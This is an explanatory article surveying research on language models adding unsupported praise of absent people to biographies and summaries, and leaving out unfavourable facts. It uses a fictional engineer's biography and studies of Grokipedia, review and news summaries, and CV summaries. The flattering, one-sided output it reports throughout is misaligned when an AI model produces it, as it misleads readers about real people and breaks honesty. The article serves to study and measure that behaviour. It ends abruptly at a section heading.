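# Flattery of absent third parties in model-generated biographies and summaries

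## What unsupported praise of a third party is

Unsupported praise is a positive evaluation of a person that the available sources neither state nor justify. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce it in biographies, obituaries, speaker introductions, and summaries of interviews and reports, for example by calling the subject "visionary" or "widely respected". The person praised is a third party if they are neither the user nor the model and are absent from the conversation. Researchers have written a great deal about chatbots that flatter their users, but there is much less direct evidence on praise of third parties.

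To illustrate the definition, suppose a user pastes in the following notes on a fictional engineer and asks for a short biography.

- Marta Ellison, water engineer, led a pipe replacement programme from 2009 to 2016.
- Ellison won a regional award in 2014.
- Ellison finished the programme fourteen months late.
- Auditors criticised Ellison for poor records.

A model might produce this:

> Marta Ellison is a visionary, award-winning water engineer. Ellison led a pipe replacement programme from 2009 to 2016 with tireless dedication and won a regional award in 2014. Widely respected, Ellison has built a lasting legacy.

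The biography makes six statements that a reader can check against the notes, and all are true: Ellison is a water engineer; Ellison led a pipe replacement programme; the work began in 2009; it ended in 2016; Ellison won a regional award; the award came in 2014. The biography also contains five expressions of praise: "visionary", "award-winning", "tireless dedication", "widely respected" and "lasting legacy". "Award-winning" also states a fact, but it is counted only as praise because the biography mentions the award separately and the same fact would otherwise be counted twice.

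Only "award-winning" has support, because the notes record a 2014 award, though they don't use the word. The notes neither contain the other four expressions nor give facts that justify them. Someone could run one programme for seven years with or without tireless dedication. The notes include no colleague's opinion to support "widely respected" and no sign of the unusual foresight that "visionary" would need. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) reproduces promotional phrases from Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, including "lasting legacy". This phrase is the hardest to judge, because new pipes stay in the ground for decades and a generous reader might accept that as a legacy. But in a biography it normally means more than that the pipes are still there, and the notes contain nothing about how well they work.

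### False statements and missing facts

Unsupported praise is praise the writer had no grounds for, which is a different fault from a false statement. If the biography had dated the award to 2016, anyone with the notes could have caught the mistake. Nothing in the notes supports or contradicts "widely respected", and Ellison may in fact be widely respected by people whose views the notes don't include.

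This matters because common fact-checking methods discard praise before the checking starts. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) includes a typical instruction for extracting claims from biographies. A model must decide whether each sentence contains a specific and verifiable proposition, then rewrite the sentence to keep only the verifiable information, which excludes subjective and evaluative material. Applied to the first sentence about Ellison, the instruction would probably leave "Marta Ellison is an award-winning water engineer". The rule is sensible for its purpose, since a word like "visionary" can't be checked against a source. But it also removes every unsupported expression in the biography, so the text would get a perfect score when the remaining claims are checked.

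Other methods leave the matter to a judge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of factual accuracy tests from Google. In the part that tests answers about a supplied document, judge models fail a response if even one informative claim lacks grounding in the document, but they exempt claims that don't require grounding. Careful judges could disagree about whether "widely respected" is informative. A survey of water engineers could in principle settle how many of them respect Ellison, so a strict judge might fail the biography for the phrase, while a lenient judge would treat it as decoration. "Visionary" would be harder to test with a survey.

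The Ellison biography also leaves out the delay and the audit, which a check of its statements would miss. This is adverse-fact omission, the leaving out of relevant unfavourable facts that the sources contain. Accuracy and completeness can differ sharply. In their test on questions about images, Cheng and colleagues scored models separately on covering the essential facts and on avoiding contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 for coverage (68.4% to 59.9%) but lower for avoiding contradictions (57.3% to 64.7%). A similar scheme applied to the Ellison biography would find no contradiction, and would find a gap in coverage only if the list of essential facts included the delay or the audit.

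Omission and unsupported praise can also occur separately. "Ellison led a pipe replacement programme from 2009 to 2016 and won a regional award in 2014" contains no praise beyond the award but still gives a one-sided picture. "The visionary Ellison finished the programme fourteen months late, and auditors criticised the records" includes both adverse facts but keeps an unsupported compliment. The two faults tend to go together, since "visionary" reads oddly beside an audit finding, and scholars of human communication have long treated both as flattery. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), flattery frequently involves exaggeration, embellishment or the selective omission of faults, and a flattering statement can be accurate in its information but biased in its evaluation. Evaluators still have to measure the two faults separately, because a model that stops writing "visionary"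 may still leave out the audit.

### Praise of the person described and flattery of the user

In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, which includes flattering them. The label is usually wrong, or at least unproven, for the Ellison biography, though it is the obvious one when a chatbot praises someone effusively.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours that the papers called sycophantic. Every category concerns either the user's positions or the user as a person, so none covers praise of anyone else. The largest category, with 44 papers, covers models that contradict a correct answer by agreeing with a user's error. Another 12 papers cover explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work.

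Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged +1.74. A generally positive tone not directed at the user averaged −0.64, the lowest rating. That item covered only tone, and a warm tone can be harmless in a way that an invented reputation is not. The survey had no item about praise of a third party, so it doesn't show how the experts would have rated the Ellison biography.

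Studies that measure praise directly have the same boundary. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a response as sycophantic praise when it contains exaggerated compliments to the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user's claim is correct. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products, and separate it from agreement and from emotional validation. "I understand why you feel that way" evaluates nobody; "That is a brilliant insight" does. Their measure of excess is a subtraction:

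excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

Observed praise is the total strength of the compliments in a response. Warranted praise depends on how good the user's contribution was relative to what one would expect of them, so strong encouragement for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer. A response with less praise than is warranted scores zero.

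By this measure, the share of responses with excessive praise ranged from 12.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 32.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) across the four models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. Those rates don't show how often biographies contain unsupported praise, because every compliment counted was to the user. The method of subtracting warranted praise from the praise given applies better to third parties than the rates do. A third party has no contribution to grade and no expected ability to compare it with, so warranted praise becomes the amount and strength of praise that the sources justify. For Ellison, the sources justify roughly one regional award's worth of praise, set against a late finish and bad records.

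People will disagree somewhat about whether praise is unsupported. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two experienced schoolteachers to label responses for excessive praise, the teachers' agreement with each other was 0.581, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.454. People judging the Ellison biography would presumably also disagree, more over "lasting legacy" than over "visionary".

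Some definitions of sycophancy do cover behavior toward people outside the conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "false balance toward absent parties", in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of views that absent people hold. Deferring to people's opinions is quite different from praising them, but this example shows that a model's politeness can extend to people other than the user.

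Praise of a third party can also be sycophancy in the ordinary sense, when it serves to please the user. Suppose one user calls Ellison a personal hero and another sends the same notes without comment. If "visionary" appears only in the biography written for the first user, the model has told that user something welcome, and the word is both unsupported praise and sycophancy. If the two biographies are alike, the case for sycophancy is weaker. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, classifies sycophantic responses partly by the mechanisms that align them with the user, and identical biographies show no sign of such a mechanism. Sycophancy is still possible, because a model might assume that everyone who requests a biography wants a kind one. If the user is Ellison, the same praise directly flatters the user.

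### Writing from memory, from sources and from one document

The definition of unsupported praise depends on "the available sources", and what those are varies with the task.

When a user asks who someone is and supplies no source, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. A checker then has to choose a source to compare the answer against, such as an encyclopedia entry or a set of news reports, and "unsupported" means unsupported by that source. This judgment is least reliable for famous people. For example, journalists may have called a well-known engineer visionary hundreds of times in articles that the checker never consulted.

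The Ellison biography is an example of writing from supplied sources. The notes are the only evidence, and the model has to select from them and combine them. It may make an evaluation that the notes don't state if the facts in them support it, as they do for "award-winning".

Summarising one document is a narrower task. It means shortening a text while keeping its proportions, and the text may itself contain praise. If the document were a retirement speech in which Ellison's employer used the word "visionary", a summary could repeat the word without adding praise, though it ought to attribute it to the employer. A summary also has to leave things out, so a missing fact is not a fault in itself, but keeping the award while dropping both the delay and the audit is harder to excuse. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines summaries that models wrote of people's accounts of their own lives.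 The summaries shifted toward an overly positive framing of events that did not match the person's own experience. This finding is about how events were framed, not how often the person was complimented, but the people summarised were third parties in the full sense.

A model's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of factual questions correctly from memory and 73.2% with a search tool, and it scored 62.1% on responses about a supplied document. The tests measured accuracy and used different questions in each setting, but it would be unsafe to assume that praise varies less across tasks.

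### Where the praise could come from

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, and the explanations for unsupported praise point to different ones.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The training software gives the model a passage from a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing, and the model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable in that context, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. To write something new, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and continues from there. After "Widely respected, Ellison has built a lasting", the word "legacy" is very likely because so many existing texts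 continue that way, and no step in the process checks whether Ellison deserves the praise.

A base model continues text and is awkward to use as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. Developers first train the model further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then the model responds to prompts, and developers rate the responses and update the model to make highly rated ones more likely. The ratings reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

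Preference training makes an answer more likely when people or AI judges prefer it. Usually the judges compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers in the judges' place. Suppose the judges slightly favour the warmer of two Ellison biographies. The reward model can learn to score warmth slightly higher, and thousands of updates can turn that slight preference into a consistent style. Among the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Their opinion concerns behaviour toward users and doesn't establish whether a base model would already have written "visionary".

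Unsupported praise of third parties has three main explanations, and more than one may be right. One is that models learn it from genres that usually praise their subjects, such as obituaries, award citations and company profiles. Another is that preference training adds it, because judges and reward models favour answers that sound warm and generous. The third is that models tend to avoid criticising real people and to write the favourable portrait the requester seems likely to want.

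## How much praise models add to biographies and summaries

Measuring unsupported praise directly would require counting the compliments in biographies of many people, written by several models, and checking each one against the sources. The published studies do only parts of this. Some count praise but don't check it against sources, and others score the overall tone of a text or estimate its author's political leaning. Those that compare a summary's tone with that of its source mostly use texts about products or news events.

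### Biographies in Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles generated by its language model, Grok. Nearly all Grokipedia articles have a Wikipedia counterpart with the same title, so researchers can compare a model's account of a person with one by human editors. Wikipedia is an imperfect baseline, though, because if its article on a senator is too harsh, a kinder Grokipedia article may be more accurate.

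Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, came closest to counting praise. They started from the 5,000 most-viewed Wikipedia pages and kept those on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories that also had Grokipedia versions. They used only the opening section of each article, because many readers go no further. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, classified each sentence separately by whether it praised, admired or glorified something or someone. An article's score was the share of its opening sentences classified as doing so. Dropping very short openings left 170 pairs of articles on US politics, 145 on geopolitics and 59 on conspiracy theories.

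The scores in the two encyclopedias were moderately correlated, with Spearman correlations of 0.47 for US politics, 0.65 for geopolitics and 0.54 for conspiracy theories. Spearman correlations compare rankings. A value of 1 means that the subjects rank in the same order in both encyclopedias, from least praised to most praised, and 0 means that the two rankings have no consistent relationship.

A correlation of this kind can't show whether Grokipedia contains more praise than Wikipedia on average. Suppose 10%, 20% and 30% of the sentences in Wikipedia's openings on three politicians are laudatory. If a model's versions come out at 40%, 50% and 60%, the ranking is the same and the correlation is 1, but both are also true if they come out at 2%, 4% and 6%. The model has added a lot of praise in the first case and removed most of it in the second. Measuring the change requires the average difference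 between the paired scores, which Hadad and colleagues don't report.

Copying may also account for some of the agreement. Grokipedia reproduces some Wikipedia articles word for word, and Hadad and colleagues found that it does so more often for highly viewed pages, other things being equal. They drew the articles in the praise comparison from highly viewed pages. Any exact copies among them would have identical scores, raising the correlation without being evidence of how Grok writes.

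Some subjects departed sharply from the general pattern. Grokipedia's openings had more praise and less emphasis on conflict than Wikipedia's for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. Among the conspiracy pages, Grokipedia had a higher share of laudatory sentences on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones. All of these subjects belong to the American right, so they are better evidence of a political pattern than of a general tendency to praise. They are also the most extreme cases, and some large gaps would appear even if both encyclopedias praised their subjects equally, because a single changed label in an eight-sentence opening moves the score by 12.5 percentage points.

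The labels also don't show whether the source material supports the praise, because Gemma was instructed not to evaluate factual accuracy. It might well label a sentence reporting that Marta Ellison won a regional award as laudatory, although the notes on Ellison fully support it. Hadad and colleagues chose Gemma after looking over the output of several models. The other models' scores correlated moderately to highly with Gemma's, but the researchers don't report a comparison with human labels.

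A second analysis in the same paper looked at praise and criticism that the articles report, rather than praise in the encyclopedia's own voice. If an article mentions that a senator credited Trump with a peace deal, that counts as support for Trump. Hadad and colleagues calculated the balance of supportive and hostile relations for each prominent person, organisation or country, and more than 75% had nearly the same balance in both encyclopedias. Grok seems to have mostly preserved who supports and opposes whom, so any added praise is more likely to be in its choice of wording.

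#### An average difference in favourability

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the best available estimate of an average shift. The study covers articles on 1,394 politicians who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated each full article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

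On average, the models rated Grokipedia's article 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia's article on the same person. This is equivalent to about one article in six scoring one point higher and the rest scoring the same. The models also rated more of Grokipedia's articles as biased in either direction (39%, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's), and in both encyclopedias the bias was more often favourable than unfavourable.

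The gap varies widely between politicians. Vlahos and colleagues used a regression to estimate how it changes with the positions of a politician's party, which experts had scored on nine dimensions. Economic position mattered most. For a politician whose party is one standard deviation to the right of the average on economics, and average in every other respect, Grokipedia's advantage grows from 0.165 to 0.391 points. For one whose party is equally far to the left, Wikipedia's article is more favourable by 0.061 points, a reversal that a general tendency to flatter people wouldn't produce.

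The four models disagreed widely on the amount of bias. Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral, and all four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles. But they rarely rated an article in opposite directions, and all four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. The difference between the encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about how favourable either one is. Vlahos and colleagues didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

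An article could earn a favourable rating of +1 by calling a minister visionary or by leaving out a corruption inquiry, so the 0.165 points mix unsupported praise with the omission of adverse facts, and perhaps with warranted praise that Wikipedia lacks. Vlahos and colleagues say the earlier study, by Hadad and colleagues, found more laudatory framing in US politics articles generally, but that study reported it only for the outliers. The two teams also examined different versions of Grokipedia. The average length of the politicians' articles fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between versions, which could easily have altered the tone.

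#### Political lean is a different measurement

The largest study of politicians' biographies in Grokipedia, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), measured political lean rather than praise. It compared articles on 1,614 current and former American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences.

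Two sentences about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, show what the classifier responds to. Wikipedia reports that he signed a law banning abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia reports the same act but introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for the Wikipedia sentence and almost 1 for the Grokipedia sentence. Whether the added phrase is praise depends on the reader's view of abortion, and the record may well support it, so it shouldn't be counted as unsupported praise just because it sounds conservative.

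In February 2026, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The 590 Democratic biographies differed by only 0.001 on average. Koch and Posztos used congressional voting records, available for 1,022 of the politicians, to place each one on a scale from liberal to conservative. In the November data, the more conservative a politician was, the further right the biography leaned, and this slope was about twice as steep in Grokipedia (0.437) as in Wikipedia (0.210). Grokipedia's biographies leaned further left than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative.

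Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, politicians at both ends of the spectrum should get extra praise. The favourability ratings support only half of this, since Vlahos and colleagues found Grokipedia kinder to the economic right but not to the economic left. The studies may differ because one covers Americans and the other covers ministers worldwide. A biography can also use a politician's own vocabulary without being kind about them. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't separate taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so their suggestion remains a guess.

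### Public figures and invented people

Grokipedia is only one product, and its results may partly reflect how xAI built it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) covered a wider range of models with a simpler test. Rozado asked 20 conversational models about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. Each model answered 15 prompts per person, such as one asking for the most important facts to know about them. GPT-4o mini then labelled each answer's sentiment towards the person as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

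The conversational models tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about figures on the right, and their tone varied more for those on the right. These findings concern sentiment towards named people who are absent from the conversation, so they are more relevant to flattery of absent third parties than a score for political lean would be. They also show that models don't treat every public figure with the same warmth.

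Without comparing the texts with sources, we can't tell how much of the positive sentiment was unsupported. A model should write less positively about a governor who went to prison than about one who didn't. If the left-wing and right-wing figures on the list had different records, some difference in sentiment would be correct. The three-point scale is also coarse, so a dry list of real achievements and a page of empty superlatives could both score +1. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

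Invented people avoid the problem of differing records, because they have no record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about one million personas, which are profiles of imaginary people that researchers use to simulate surveys. They varied how much of each profile came from a model:

- The simplest profiles contained only an age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data, and no model took part.
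- In the next kind, a model chose facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists.
- A fuller kind added open-ended details such as political views and hobbies.
- For the most detailed kind, the model wrote a free description of the person.

Li and colleagues scored the profiles with TextBlob, a program that rates how positive and how subjective a text's wording is. Both scores rose as the models supplied more detail, and the free descriptions were significantly more positive than the rest. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community". Words about hardship were notably absent, though any real population includes people who are ill, lonely or in debt. The models wrote this way even though the instructions called for realistic and unbiased personas.

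Part of the rise may come from the format. A table entry such as "Age: 27" has no sentiment to score, while almost any paragraph about a person's life contains some emotional words. A phrase like "proud of her heritage" can describe how someone feels without praising them. Format is a weaker explanation for the missing hardship, since a paragraph can mention a divorce as easily as a loving family.

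These results suggest that models may add more praise when they have few facts and must fill space. The notes on Ellison contain four short facts, so a writer who needs 300 words must either repeat them or invent something. Li and colleagues' personas give a fair idea of what models tend to invent, but the finding needs to be tested on real people before it is applied to them, because a model asked to invent a person is allowed to make things up.

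### Summaries of reviews, interviews and news

Researchers can compare the tone of a model's summary directly with that of its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, using 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3 Mini summarised them. GPT-4o mini then classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of category as a shift in tone.

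*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 26.42% of summaries fell into a different category from their source. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gave 21.86%, but the published figure is the one to cite for the overall rate. The published version covers two more models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which probably accounts for at least part of the increase.

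Both percentages combine shifts in every direction, so neither shows that summaries become more positive. The first version gives the directions separately for each of its four models, and the average shares of all summaries are as follows.

| Shift from source to summary | Interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
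| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In both columns, the most common shift was to neutral, from negative in the interviews and from positive in the reviews. Only 2.8% of interview summaries and 3.9% of review summaries became positive when their source was not. More review summaries moved toward negative than toward positive, mostly because Phi-3 Mini turned 21.2% of the reviews from positive to neutral, compared with 6.2% to 7.4% for the other three models. Positive to neutral was the most common shift in reviews for all four models, but the other three had much closer numbers of upward and downward shifts, and one of the Llama models had slightly more upward ones.

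The shifts depend partly on the tone of the sources, because a collection full of enthusiastic reviews gives a model many chances to reduce positivity and few to add it. Some of the shifts will also be classifier errors, and others may be reasonable. In one example, a customer praised several features of a tablet but said they were returning it. GPT-4o mini classified the review as neutral and the summary, which concentrated on the faults, as negative. The summary arguably got the customer's verdict right.

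Changes in tone can influence readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment from the published study in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Alessa and colleagues describe the first group as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

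The experiment shows what a large shift can do but doesn't estimate the effect of a typical summary. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, a change that occurred in only 0.1% to 2.2% of summaries in the first version's results. The participants were also judging gadgets rather than people. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa gives summaries of students' profiles for school admissions as an example of where a shift in framing could change how a person is perceived. This effect is plausible and worth testing.

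#### News summaries in web browsers

The models in that study are small or old by current standards. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of three browsers that people were using in early 2026: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Each browser summarised the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

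One of their measures comes fairly close to praise of people. GPT-5.2 judged whether each text was positive, neutral or negative towards the Democrats and towards the Republicans, including each party's politicians and policies. The browsers removed political praise far more often than they added it. Of the summaries of articles that favoured the Republicans, 41.2% were neutral, compared with 34.9% for articles that favoured the Democrats. Articles that were neutral towards a party got neutral summaries more than 95% of the time.

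The summaries also toned down criticism, though less evenly. They took a more neutral stance for 33.3% of articles hostile to the Democrats, but only 22.6% of those hostile to the Republicans. Of the summaries of angry articles, 56.1% were less angry than the originals. Summaries were more impersonal for 72.7% of articles with a personal tone, and less lively for 78% of the most engaging articles. Xia and colleagues attribute the loss of liveliness to the summaries' dense, formulaic style.

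A model can neutralise the tone of a text as well as exaggerate it. Its summary may drop a journalist's praise, such as "visionary", as well as criticism, such as "disgraceful". The Edge browser neutralised 53% of articles that favoured the Republicans, while the Comet browser neutralised 31%. This difference suggests that a product's design matters as well as the task.

The study's measure of negativity has only two values, negative and not negative, so a glowing summary of a plain article would register no change. The stance measure could detect the added praise, but only for a party as a whole, so it could miss a summary that flattered one Republican senator when the article was neutral about the party. Xia and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human ones for only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The labels were right 92% of the time for stance towards the Democrats and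 82% for stance towards the Republicans, which is good enough for the large differences but makes very low rates of added praise uncertain.

### Summaries of people

There are fewer studies of summaries about individuals, and most of them concern hiring. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million summaries of artificial CVs for particular job openings. They told the models to write three factual sentences and one evaluating how well the applicant suited the job, and not to include unsupported qualifications.

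The CVs listed job titles, dates and standard descriptions of duties from a US government database of occupations. They didn't record how well anyone had performed, so a summary that called an applicant "outstanding" would have had no basis. Nghiem and colleagues scored the summaries with VADER, a tool that adds up the emotional values of individual words to give a score from −1 to 1. The averages were clearly positive, at 0.70 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.50 for Gemma 9B.

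The 0.70 score doesn't show how much praise the models added, because VADER also gives positive values to ordinary working words such as "support" and "care". A nurse's own list of duties would already score above zero. Nghiem and colleagues didn't report scores for the CVs, because they wanted to know whether models treat applicants differently according to race and gender. Running VADER on the CVs would show how much of the positive tone the models added.

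The study's main experiment isolates one kind of unsupported evaluation. A model received the same CV eight times with different names, chosen to suggest different races and genders. Average sentiment differed by no more than about 0.01. The factual sentences were largely stable, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mostly in rare, extreme cases and more so in the open-source models. Because only the name changed, nothing in the CV can justify these differences. They didn't consistently help or harm any group, but they made the evaluation of an individual applicant a little arbitrary, which an average would hide.

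Scores like these may also miss what readers notice. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines CV summaries with several automatic measures, including regard, which estimates how favourably a text presents a person. The researchers then showed pairs of summaries to hiring experts to check whether the measures matched differences people care about. The experts generally had clear preferences, but they saw only the summaries, not the CVs. They could therefore judge which summary was more compelling, but not whether its compliments were supported, and an unsupported compliment might make a summary more compelling.

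Most research on meeting summaries is about who gets included and whether they are represented correctly. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of debates in the European Parliament, distinguishes leaving speakers out from misstating their positions. These measures don't cover tone, so they wouldn't detect it if a summary represented every speaker accurately but called one of them "eloquent".

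In one of the 154 life-story interviews in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, a woman described her childhood, work and family. A human reader's summary includes both that she was "very good" at shorthand and that she felt so overwhelmed during training for her first job that she didn't take it. A small Llama model's summary leaves out that episode. It describes her as a secretary who "excelled and eventually became a top performer", and the themes it lists for her life include hard work, determination and resilience. The full interview is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether she called herself a top performer. But even if she did, the omission makes her career look smoother than it was.

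Other summaries in the same study were unfairly negative. One man described early success at school and a later addiction connected to his family, but a model summarized his life as having revolved entirely around addiction. Another model attributed "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described growing up with few positive experiences of them. These are serious exceptions to the overly positive framing that the researchers noticed. A model that compresses a long life into a paragraph may exaggerate whichever theme it focuses on, good or bad.

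### Higher average tone without added praise

A rise in average tone wouldn't prove that models add praise, because removing criticism also raises the average. Xia and colleagues had 835 articles favourable to the Republicans and 4,203 hostile to them. If 41.2% of the favourable articles lose their praise, about 340 summaries become less favourable. If 22.6% of the hostile articles lose their criticism, about 950 become more favourable. The average stance towards Republicans therefore rises because there were far more hostile articles, even though the browsers muted praise at nearly twice the rate at which they muted criticism and rarely added praise.

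The same process would help a person with bad press and hurt one with good press. The first person's gain may involve omitting adverse facts, but it isn't unsupported praise. The 0.165-point advantage in Grokipedia should also be interpreted cautiously, because ratings of whole articles can't distinguish an added compliment from an omitted scandal.

I would expect the amount of added praise to depend mostly on what the model is doing and whom it is describing.

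The evidence so far fits that. Free descriptions of invented people became warmer, Grokipedia described some politicians more favorably than others, and summaries of news and reviews more often lost strong feeling than gained it. None of these studies shows that models praise everyone more than the sources justify. But none of them tested the simplest case, a short biography of a little-known person like Ellison, so they don't rule out excess praise there.

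## The view that praise comes from the genres models learned

Many texts about individuals are written by people who wish them well. Employers write staff profiles, prize committees write award citations, speakers supply their own biographies to conferences, and relatives write obituaries. On the genre view, a model that praises Marta Ellison is following a genre prior, a learned expectation of how that kind of text usually reads. A model could do this even if it was not trained to please users and was not reluctant to criticise real people.

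### How people write about people

Obituaries are the best-documented of these genres. Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, analysed American obituaries from the past 30 years, which averaged about 175 words. They describe obituaries as "curated highlights" that people close to the deceased choose to share. They searched for words from a dictionary that psychologists associate with ten basic values. Words for benevolence (care for people one is close to) appeared in 75.7% of obituaries, words for tradition, including religion, in 80.2%, and words for achievement in fewer than a quarter.

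These percentages count value words, which often aren't compliments. In one of the study's sample sentences, the benevolence words are "wife", "mother", "caring" and "friend", and only "caring" is praise. An obituary that only named a woman's husband and children could count as benevolent. The results are more useful as a guide to the kind of praise in family obituaries. A model that had learned to write about people mainly from such obituaries would call Ellison loving or devoted. "Visionary" and "award-winning" sound more like business publicity.

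Shorter tributes are also favourable. *Mourning the lost* examined brief online eulogies for people who died of COVID-19 and found positive wording about the dead whatever their gender, along with gender stereotypes. Markowitz and colleagues similarly found that men were remembered more for achievement and power, and women more for benevolence. A model could learn this difference and praise a man's leadership and a woman's kindness even when their records are identical.

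Genre can affect whether a word is a compliment. Gatt (2026), in *De mortuis nil nisi bonum dicendum*, studied the words "chameleon" and "chameleon-like". They were overwhelmingly favourable in obituaries but more neutral in a large collection of general web text, and most native speakers surveyed took them negatively. The study covers only two closely related words in opinionated obituaries, so it doesn't establish how much obituaries praise people overall. Some newspapers print obituaries by staff writers who judge their subjects quite harshly.

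Press releases combine information with promotion. De Cock and Granger (2021), in *Stance in press releases versus business news*, compared three-word sequences in about a million words of corporate press releases and a similar amount of business news. The sequences that were unusually common in press releases differed significantly from those that were unusually common in the news, particularly in how they expressed evaluation and personal attitudes. This supports the idea that genre affects evaluative language even when both genres cover business. But the study looks at company communications as a whole and doesn't measure how often they praise people.

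Some of the news that models learn from also began as publicity. National newspapers tend to cut promotional wording when they rewrite a press release, but trade publications often keep it. The argument that award citations, staff profiles and speaker biographies favour praise is based more on who writes them than on counts of compliments. A prize committee has to explain why the winner deserved the prize, and few speakers describe themselves unflatteringly in the biographies they send to conference organisers.

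The people who write these texts often have grounds for their praise that they don't state. A daughter who calls her father generous may be drawing on forty years of knowing him. When a model writes a similar sentence about someone else, the sentence isn't based on any such experience, so the praise can be unsupported even if it was justified in the training texts.

Human language also leans positive in general. Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, report on human ratings of 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in ten languages. The words leaned positive, and the bias didn't depend much on how common a word was. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had found the same for more than 10,000 of the most frequent English words.

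This general bias only weakly supports the genre view. It concerns vocabulary in general rather than evaluations of people, and a model that matched it would be only as positive as ordinary writing. The bias could explain why a model's prose is mildly cheerful, but not why a biography of Ellison contains four unsupported compliments. The genre view can explain those only if some genres praise people much more than ordinary writing does and something leads the model to draw on them.

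### Expected praise as a mixture of genres

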